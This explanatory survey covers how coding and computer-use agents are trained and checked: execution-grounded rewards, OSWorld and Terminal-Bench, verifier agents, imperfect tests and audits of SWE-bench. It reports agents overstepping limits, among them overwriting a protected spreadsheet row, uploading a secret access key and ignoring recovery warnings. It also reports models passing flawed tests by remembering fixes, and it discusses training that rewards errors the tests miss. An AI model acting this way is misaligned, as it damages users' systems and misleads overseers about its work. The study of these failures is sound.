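Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, look for the mistake by running the model's program and a correct one on the first input that the model's program fails, and recording the variables in both. In the example, `ordered` is [3, 5, 5] in the failing program and [3, 5] in a correct program that uses `set`. The values first differ after the second line, so only the tokens in that line receive the negative advantage. If a program crashes or doesn't compile, the system takes the location from the error message. A separate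 language model helps match the recorded values to lines of code.

They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model with several methods and measured the percentage of problems it solved with one attempt:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| Standard GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| Ignoring code that never ran | 78.7 | 67.0 |
| Locating the first difference, with a 1.5-billion debugging model | 78.9 | 66.1 |
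| Locating the first difference, with a 7-billion debugging model | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| Locating the first difference, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83.7 | 67.8 |

With the 7-billion-parameter debugging model, the method beat standard GRPO by 3.1 points on HumanEval, or about five problems, and took 18% longer. Choosing random locations removed most of the gain, so finding the right location seems to matter. Kumar and colleagues stress that the trained model beat the smallest debugging model's score of 70.7% on HumanEval, which suggests that it wasn't just copying that model's knowledge. But with the smallest debugging model, the method did no better than standard GRPO on either benchmark. The gain therefore depends on a second model that can interpret the runs well.

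The method also needs a correct reference program for every problem. It derives rules from the reference, such as which data structures to use, and a program that breaks them gets no reward even if it passes every test. If the reference sorts the list, a correct program that uses a loop instead might get no reward. The researchers say such cases appear to be rare. Only about 35% of the programs in training failed in a way that required comparing the two runs, and that share would be smaller for a weaker model.

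Another approach is to reward individual tokens throughout the program. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, trace syntax errors, style problems and faults from a robot simulator back to the tokens that caused them. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP. On 80 robot tasks, programs that stopped with a Python error fell from 77 to 11. Solved tasks rose from 0 to 14, compared with 30 for a 7-billion-parameter model without this training.

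These gains are large, but the experiment can't show that the token-level rewards produced them, because Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues didn't compare the method with giving the same rewards once at the end. They say such tests are still needed. Their system also spreads unit-test results evenly across the program's tokens, so it doesn't locate the cause of a wrong output.

Scoring a model's output in smaller pieces helped in one study and hurt in another. *DeepSeekMath* got better results by rewarding each step of a mathematical solution than by rewarding only the final answer, although a trained model supplied the scores. In Gehring and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 16.0% on the test problems when its value model made one prediction for each whole program, but 13.7% when it made one for every token. Detailed scores can help only if they are accurate enough, and the outcome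 is harder to predict from half a program than from a complete conversation turn.

### What a training environment needs

For a short exercise, the environment can be a Python interpreter, a set of tests, and limits on time and memory. Gehring and colleagues allowed one gigabyte of memory and ten seconds per test unless a problem had its own limits. They discarded 669 of 13,328 training problems that lacked public or private tests.

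A task from a real software project takes more preparation. Suppose the task is to fix a bug that the project's programmers have already fixed. The developer has to restore the repository, the project's collection of files, to its state before the fix. The old code may need old versions of other libraries, and the developer has to find ones that still install together. The developer also needs the command that runs the project's tests.

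Before using the task, the developer should run the tests on both versions of the code. The tests for the bug should fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, while the other tests should pass on both. Repeating the runs helps catch tests that pass or fail at random. If any remain, GRPO will reward some sessions for luck. A later section covers the effects of wrong test results.

Developers usually store the finished environment as a container, a package of files, libraries and settings that starts in the same state each time. Each attempt needs a fresh copy, because an agent may delete a file or leave a program running, which would affect the next attempt. Blocking internet access stops an agent from downloading the published fix, but then the container must already include everything the project needs.

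Running the tests can also take a long time. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step. If each answer had required a five-minute test suite, testing over 10,400 steps would have taken about 440,000 machine-hours. Even with 512 machines running at once, the tests would have added 36 days to training. *DeepSeek-R1* proposes running evaluations in the background while training continues, so that one slow test doesn't delay the rest.

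Gehring and colleagues also used separate machines to generate programs and to update the model. A run took about 20 hours for either model size. The 8-billion-parameter model required 288 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 5,800 processor-hours, and the 70-billion-parameter model required 2,304, or about 46,000 processor-hours. More than half of the processors in each run were used to generate programs.

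### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time. With 256 attempts, the probability of at least one right answer (pass@256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises from 2% to 60%, but pass@256 hardly changes. When training improves pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, it has probably increased how often the model produces solutions it could already find.

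*DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers, but not the chance that at least one was right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested several families of models and reached the stronger conclusion that all the reasoning paths of the trained models were already present in their base models. On some problems, the base model could find a correct path that the trained model no longer found, so training had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

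The results for RLEF are partly consistent with this. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 12.6 points with three programs per problem, but by only 4.2 points, from 50.3% to 54.5%, when it could choose ten programs from 100. Gehring and colleagues think training made the model's programs less varied. The trained model was still ahead with 100 programs, though, and it had learned to use error messages, which had barely helped it before training. Some people would call that a new ability, even if the untrained model could have written the same programs by chance.

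*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims instead that training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easier to harder. This could plausibly help because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails. A model already trained on easier problems may start to solve a few of the harder ones, and training can then build on those successes. An experiment that uses one fixed set of problems could miss this effect.

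R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show whether training gave the model new abilities, because both figures are averages for single attempts. DeepSeek describes the training as unlocking potential that the base model already had. The base model had read a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have seen many examples of the reasoning that later became common in R1-Zero's answers. Nobody reported how many tasks the original robot model would have solved with hundreds of attempts, so the rise from 0 to 14 solved tasks isn't clear evidence of a new ability either.

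Pass@k can make a base model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Coding problems give a fairer comparison because a wrong program is much less likely to pass a long list of hidden tests by luck. Pass@k can also miss a rare ability if k is too small. When k is 256, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will probably fail every time, and training that makes the solution common would then look as if it had created a new ability.

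There is better evidence that training makes models more reliable than that it lets them solve new problems, at least in the mathematics experiments and with ordinary amounts of training. This conclusion is less certain for long training and for agents, which can learn to gather information missing from the original question. A user who has good tests and can run hundreds of attempts may get many of the same solutions from a base model. A model whose first answer is usually correct is much more useful to someone without tests, who can't tell which attempt is right.

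## Operating real systems and checking what changed

Coding agents that learn from whole sessions edit files and run commands as well as writing programs. Other agents fill in web forms, update databases or change a server's settings. Much of this work returns no value for a unit test to compare, so the checker inspects the system's state, which includes its files, database records, messages, settings and running programs.

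### Checking an office task

Suppose that on 7 October a user asks an agent to move last month's invoices to a folder called "September" and email a summary to the accountant. The agent replies that it has moved 14 invoices and sent the summary. A checker, which could be a person or a script, would look in several places:

| Where to look | What should be there | A mistake this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
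| Accounting database | A list of all invoices dated September, to compare with the folder | The agent missed an invoice with an unusual file name |
| September folder | Every invoice on that list, with its contents unchanged | A file is damaged, or an August invoice is there too |
| Original folder | No September invoices | The agent copied the files instead of moving them |
| Invoice records | Links that open the files in their new location | The move broke the links |
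| Mail server's log | One message, delivered to the accountant | The message is still a draft, or went to someone else |
| The message itself | Totals that match the invoices | The agent left an invoice out of the sum |

The accounting database matters most because it gives the checker a list of invoices that the agent didn't produce. If the agent overlooked a fifteenth invoice, its folder, summary and closing message would still be consistent.

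The checker should also look for side effects, which are changes the user didn't ask for. The agent may have overwritten an older invoice with the same file name, made the folder public so the accountant could open it, or left a script running. The checker can find many side effects by recording the system's state before the task and comparing it with the state afterwards. On a machine in regular use, some differences, such as new mail or an automatic update, have nothing to do with the agent, so somebody has to decide which ones to ignore.

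The final state can also hide a mistake. If the agent emailed the invoices to the wrong person and then deleted that message from the Sent folder, the mailbox would look correct, and only the server's log would show what happened. The user has to clarify whether "last month's invoices" includes one dated 30 September that arrived on 2 October, because the request doesn't specify this and no inspection can settle it.

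### How Terminal-Bench and OSWorld prepare and score a machine

A benchmark has to give every agent the same conditions, so its developers prepare the machine and write the checks in advance. Terminal-Bench gives agents 89 tasks to complete in a terminal, such as compiling code or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a container to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution.

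Each attempt starts in a new container, so nothing carries over from earlier ones. The agent works until it finishes or runs out of time, and the tests then check what it left in the container. The score is the share of tasks solved. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) measured it with Harbor, the benchmark's official software. The reference solution lets developers confirm that a task is possible and that at least one correct result passes the tests.

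Even carefully checked benchmark tasks can need correction. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) report that every task received substantial checking from people and language models. Harbor's catalogue still lists 26 tasks changed in version 2.1 to fix bugs, adjust time limits or resources, or make the tests harder to exploit. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that benchmark tasks often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may be weak evidence of performance on routine jobs.

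OSWorld tests agents on a full desktop, usually running Linux. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a snapshot (a saved copy of a virtual machine) and a script that inspects the machine at the end. The snapshot includes the open programs, files and window layout. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Reloading the snapshot resets the machine.

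By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark, but the benchmark's tasks are short. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the originals. One task is to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records, a policy document and an earlier report.

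Real websites change their layout and block automated visitors, so Yuan and colleagues built their own versions of 31 sites, including an email service and a bank. Before a task, the setup software loads each site's data from a structured file. Afterwards, the checker reads the site's final data and any files the agent uploaded. Each attempt has its own data, so several agents can use one site without affecting each other. Most of the sites have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly so an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real Gmail.

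Some tasks change while the agent is working. In one, the agent must record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while new chat messages change the budget and the permitted supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval. Both mistakes are visible in the final spreadsheet, regardless of what the agents reported.

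The checker compares the final state with about 27 checkpoints per task on average. The agent can satisfy them in any order, so it can use different methods. Scripts do most of the scoring. For things a script can't check, such as whether an email suits its context, a language model answers fixed yes-or-no questions, which account for 11.53% of the total score.

Choosing checkpoints is as hard as choosing unit tests. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the checker checks only which places the route passes through, a driving route through the same places would earn full credit. To find such gaps, Yuan and colleagues had two people complete each task and reviewed attempts by several strong agents.

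### Completed tasks and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 produces two scores from the same checkpoints. Let sᵢ be the share of the credit that an agent earns on task i, from 0 to 1, and N the number of tasks. The partial score is

100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

The completion score, which Yuan and colleagues treat as the main result, is

100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

The table gives both for five models, each allowed up to 500 steps per task. The first three could take several actions in one step.

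| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |

The choice of score can change the ranking. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but well behind it on completed tasks.

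The two scores for Claude Opus 4.8 imply that it earned an average of (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43% of the available credit on the tasks it failed to complete, so it had partly done many of them. A developer may find this encouraging, but a user whose agent moved the invoices and didn't email the accountant still has to find out what is missing.

GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it should be compared with 54.8%, not 20.6%. It doesn't show what share of tasks the model completed, which in principle could be anywhere from zero, if the model earned 72.6% of the credit on every task, to 72.6%, if it earned full credit on some tasks and none on the rest.

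Even two partial scores may come from different tasks. Yuan and colleagues used all 108 tasks in the release of 24 June 2026. *RSIAgent* (2026) used the release of 8 August and only the 82 tasks that run offline. A fair comparison needs the same release, task set, step limit and kind of score.

Long tasks widen the gap between the two scores because a single mistake prevents completion. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of 27 checkpoints, it would earn 95% of the credit on average but complete only 0.95²⁷ ≈ 25% of the tasks. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. Still, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes.

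Agents could find some of these mistakes by inspecting their own work, but they rarely do. Recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7% of each model's activity in Yuan and colleagues' analysis. On the expense claim, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the form, but never checked that the submitted fields were correct.

### When the script is wrong

A script that inspects the final state can still reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models examined the full record of each attempt, and people reviewed every case where the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. In 10.7% of the attempts, the agent had in fact completed the task. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible or something in the environment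 had blocked it.

On OSWorld-Verified, 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong. One of its tasks asks the agent to display the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery. On WorkArena, whose scripts check specific records and fields in business software, none of the 24 verdicts were wrong. Structured records may be easier to check than an open-ended desktop task, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest error rate.

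Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their review can't show how often scripts pass incorrect work. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, then checked the scripts' results by hand. They found no false passes, but two reviewers agreed on 34 false fails, enough to raise the agent's success rate from 55.9% to about 65%.

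Some false fails occurred because the script didn't allow for every valid result. One task was to switch a browser's language to Korean, which the agent did with a command instead of through the menus, and the script rejected the result. Another task was to name a photo of Mount Hua after the mountain. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg".

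### Agents that inspect the machine

Writing a script for every task takes a lot of work, and the script recognises only the solutions its author expected. A language model can judge more varied solutions by reading the agent's screenshots and actions, but it can't see a file or setting that never appeared on the screen. Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, a verifying agent that can also inspect the machine.

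VAGEN starts with the evidence that is easiest to check, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's reasoning about its plans. If these don't show whether the agent completed the task, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it inspects the machine by running shell commands or Python, or by using the mouse and keyboard. For example, it can check whether an agent bought a particular book by opening the shop's order page, which takes far fewer steps than buying the book.

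Cui and colleagues compared several verifiers on the 361 tasks, checking each against the manually corrected verdicts. Every verifier used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Verifier | What it examines | Verdicts that were right | Failed attempts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 73.8% | about 23% |
| AndroidGen | All actions and the final screenshot | 80.2% | about 12% |
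| FullTrajEval | All actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | about 24% |
| ProRe | The machine, with the record as a cross-check | 87.3% | about 19% |
| VAGEN | The record first, then the machine if needed | 92.9% | about 11% |

A verifier that only reads the record can keep false passes low. AndroidGen approved about as few failed attempts as VAGEN, but it rejected 23% of the successful ones, compared with 5% for VAGEN. FullTrajEval rejected only about 11% of the successful attempts but approved twice as many failed ones. VAGEN kept both kinds of error low, and inspecting the machine seems to have helped. When Cui and colleagues removed its tools for inspecting the machine, its agreement with the verdicts of hand-written scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. VAGEN still approved about one failed attempt in nine, while the scripts approved none. Its advantage over the scripts is that nobody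 has to write one for each task.

VAGEN's verdicts also worked as training rewards. A seven-billion-parameter agent trained with them on 6,000 synthetic tasks improved from 22.4% to 34.3% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 30.5% when ProRe supplied the rewards.

Cui and colleagues give several reasons for restricting a verifying agent to reading:

- A verifier that creates a missing file or changes a setting would destroy the evidence it is supposed to examine.
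- If the machine stays the same, the verifier can repeat its inspection and take a majority vote without a slow reset each time.
- On a real system, a mistaken deletion or purchase by the verifier might be impossible to reverse.

In their experiments, they applied the restriction only when VAGEN repeated its inspections, and enforced it loosely, with written instructions and a second model that judged whether an action was allowed. VAGEN did only slightly worse without the restriction, so it seems to have made few harmful changes on its own. That isn't much protection for a real system. Giving the verifier an account without write permission is safer, and Cui and colleagues recommend limited permissions and a sandbox. Even then, reading can sometimes change the system. For instance, opening an email may mark it as read.

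Another option is to let the verifier run any program on a copy of the system. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for five recorded attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, repeating the commands in fresh containers and capturing the final state. One model role listed each task's requirements without seeing the agent's work, so that the work couldn't lead it to accept an easier goal. The roles that planned the checks had read-only access, while another role could write and run programs. Ordinary software then combined the results into a verdict, and no model could award a pass directly.

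The system picked a successful attempt for 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a verifier that used the same model but only read the record. At least one attempt had succeeded on 86 tasks, so 86 was the most any verifier could get. Two of the system's six misses happened because it couldn't run an image-processing model the checks required. In two others, it based its checks on files the agent had changed, and approved a failed attempt.

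Sun and colleagues also ran the verifier while an agent was working, so that the agent could correct the faults it found. The number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved rose from 63 to 73 out of 87. The agent solved 16 tasks that it had failed without the verifier and failed 6 that it had solved, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The verifier also sent the agent back to work up to three times if the agent tried to stop without approval. The whole process took about ten times as long, so a fair test would give the unaided agent the same extra time.

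### Using an old program's tests to check a new one

Some engineering projects already have a good check because an older version of the system works and has tests. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, described porting its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's existing test suite supplied the feedback.

A port is unusually well suited to this kind of check because the new program should do what the old one did. The expected results existed before anyone wrote the new code, so they are independent of it as long as the model can't edit the tests. A test that runs a small JavaScript program and compares its output with the expected result can work on both versions, since it doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Rust's compiler adds another check by rejecting many memory errors, except in code marked as unsafe.

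Passing the suite shows that the new version matches the old one only where somebody wrote a test, and users of a widely used program may depend on behaviour that nobody tested. If the old program had a fault and a test requires the faulty result, a port that passes will keep the fault. The tests also don't show whether people can understand and maintain the new code, and they reveal a slowdown only if they measure speed.

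Developers can extend the check by running both versions on real users' programs and investigating any differences.

### Costs and hazards

Running an agent on a real system is slow and expensive. At $72.40 per task, one run of Claude Opus 4.8 through all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks costs about $7,800, or about $350 per completed task, compared with about $185 per completed task for Claude Opus 4.7. The software also waits three seconds after each action so that the screen can update. When Claude Opus 4.7 took one action at a time, it averaged 318 steps per task, which adds about 16 minutes of waiting per task. Training multiplies the time and money needed because each task takes many attempts. Harbor can run thousands of containers at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

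The results can also change from day to day. Merrill and Shaw lost confidence in an early Terminal-Bench task to download a YouTube video, because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots and a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Dong and colleagues describe an agent that got an error from its search engine and then had to prove to Google that it was human. Neither failure is much evidence about the agent's reasoning. Timing causes trouble even on a controlled site. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement moves around the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

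Controlled copies of websites avoid most of this variation, but they also remove difficulties that the agent will meet in use. An agent that passes on MailHub may fail on a real mailbox with years of messages, a different layout and a login that expires. An agent can also fail a task in a test environment that it could have completed on a real system, as with the battery task, which was possible on an ordinary laptop. Before relying on a result, a developer should test the agent on a copy of the system where it will work, with the same software versions and permissions.

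Agents can also do damage while making progress on the task. Yuan and colleagues added checks for side effects to some of their tasks. One agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site along with a secret access key. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio when about 398 megabytes were free. A third repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. A checker that tested only for the requested upload or audio file would miss this damage.

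Resetting a virtual machine doesn't recall emails the agent has sent or reverse payments it has made. A sandbox must therefore block outside connections, or limit them to approved addresses, before the agent starts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests of its models had reached the systems of real organisations.

On a working system, the safest approach is to check the result before any step that can't be undone. In the invoice example, the agent could move copies of the files and save the summary as a draft. The checker would then compare both with the accounting database, and the user would approve the draft before the agent sent it and deleted the originals. This takes longer and requires the user to be present, but a missing invoice would be found before the accountant received the wrong total.

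## What a passed test or a machine-checked proof establishes

If a checker compares an agent's summary with the accounting database and finds an invoice missing, the agent has made a mistake. If the checker finds no difference, the summary may still be wrong in a way that nobody thought to check. Program tests have the same limit. A machine-checked proof establishes more, because it covers every case of the theorem it proves, but somebody still has to check that it is the right theorem.

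### What a pass leaves open

A sound test is one that every correct program passes, so a program that fails it is wrong. Passing doesn't prove that a program is correct. For example, `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes the test on [4, 9, 2] but is still wrong.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a NATO conference in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Programs with few possible inputs are an exception, because a developer can try them all. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion inputs, which a fast computer can test in minutes. A function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

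Developers can test a random sample instead. If a program passes n tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use, they can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of those inputs, or about 0.3% after a thousand passes. But the sample has to resemble real use. Suppose `sorted(xs)[-2]` is meant to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and each test list contains three random whole numbers between one and a million. The code goes wrong only when the largest number is repeated, which happens in about 1.5 lists per million, so a thousand tests have a 0.15% chance of exposing the fault. If users then run the code on exam marks out of ten, it will fail often because the top mark is often repeated.

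A test also needs the right output to compare with, and finding that output can be as hard as writing the program. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. It is easy to see that the answer for [5, 5, 3] is 3, but nobody knows exactly what a correct weather simulation should output. Benchmark developers often run a reference solution and record its output as the right answer. If the reference is wrong, the test rejects correct programs and accepts programs that make the same mistake.

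*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that HumanEval had too few tests and that about 11% of its reference solutions had faults. The paper added tests with a system called EvalPlus, in which ChatGPT suggested some inputs for each problem, a program altered them to make many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. The new tests lowered pass rates and moved two open models that had scored below ChatGPT ahead of it.

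### How many accepted answers are right

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers that the test accepts) and b the false-fail rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). Right answers that pass make up p(1 − b) of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)a. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

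p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for hard problems and 100 of them are correct. The test accepts all 100, along with 5% of the 900 wrong programs, which is 45. Only about 69% of the 145 accepted programs are correct, even though the test rejects 95% of wrong ones.

The table gives the share for other values of p and a, with b still at 0.

| Share of answers that are right | Test accepts 20% of wrong answers | 5% | 1% |
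|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

False fails have a smaller effect on the share of accepted programs that are right. If the test in the example also rejected 30% of the right programs, that share would be 61% instead of 69%. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for verifiers that check reasoning one step at a time. The system builds on a wrong step if the verifier passes it, but can often ask the model for another attempt if the verifier rejects a right one.

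Generating programs until one passes doesn't make that program more likely to be right, though. The chance is still 69%, and on a problem the model can't solve at all, any program that passes is wrong. If each wrong program had an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 100 wrong programs passed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%. Real attempts aren't independent, because they often repeat the same misreading. Cai and colleagues point out that extra sampling reduces random variation but may leave a shared error unchanged.

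### Training on an imperfect test

If a passing answer earns a reward of 1 and a failing answer 0, the expected reward is the probability of passing:

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

With a at 0.05 and b at 0.20, the average reward is 0.05 + 0.75p. It ranges from 0.05 for a model that is never right to 0.80 for one that is always right. Greater accuracy still raises the average reward as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

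This assumes that the test's mistakes are random, meaning every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and every right answer has the same chance of failing. Random mistakes weaken the training signal without pointing it in the wrong direction. If both chances, a and b, were 0.4, the gap in expected reward between a right answer and a wrong one would be 0.2 instead of 1. On problems the model solves half the time, training would need roughly 25 times as many answers for an equally clear signal, because the gap is a fifth as large and the rewards vary as much as before.

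Errors in test suites are mostly systematic. For example, if the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, a suite whose lists contain no repeated numbers always accepts `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which is wrong when the largest number appears twice. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, and q the share that are wrong in ways the tests always miss. If the tests catch all other errors and never reject a right answer, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the expected reward is p + q. The model can raise it by increasing either p or q.

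Training on tests can preserve errors that the tests miss, just as training on human approval can preserve errors that people miss. Accepted answers can even become less reliable while the model becomes more accurate. For example, if every right answer passes, training might raise the share of answers that are right from 10% to 20% and the share that are wrong but still pass from 5% to 45%. Accuracy would double, but the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 67% to 31%.

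Tests that consistently reject correct programs can also misdirect training. If a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, correct programs that use a different name get no reward, and the model learns to guess the expected name. The next section covers models that exploit a test deliberately.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark released in 2023, tests models on bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Volunteers had already reported each problem on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and a programmer had fixed it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scoring works as follows:

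1. The model receives the problem report and the project's code from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. The model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. The scoring software applies the patch and runs the tests for the problem, which fail on the old code, along with other tests that already pass on it.
4. The patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

Many of the original problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems.

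OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, a test file for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports the function `get_annotation`. The problem report doesn't mention that name, so the tests crash if a correct patch names the function differently. In another 18.8% of the 138, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy problem describes a single fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

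The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3, a strong model, often failed. The flawed problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 of 500. The selection also made false passes hard to find. If a problem's tests accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed them consistently, and the problem would not have been among the 138.

A pass on a badly described problem can also suggest that the model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description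 for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after about five months, reporting that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After agents that could run the code examined them, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

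This audit did find tests weak enough to let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The difference suggests that weak tests are hard to spot, perhaps because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad patch passes.

The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Besides the tasks with weak tests, the agents' review found another 23.3% with a different fault, such as a test that requires something the instructions don't mention. If all of these were impossible to pass, no model could score more than 76.7%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of them by guessing what the tests required, working it out from the surrounding code, or remembering the original fix.

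The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the full benchmark by one person, who judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench Verified's scores with the judgment of the people who maintain the projects in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main makes it part of the project.) Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They decided whether they would accept each patch and gave a reason if not.

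The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a 34% acceptance rate, for example, became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

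Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, which makes them false passes. They rejected others only because the code was untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, so not all of the rejected half were wrong. They accepted about as many patches from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on quality.

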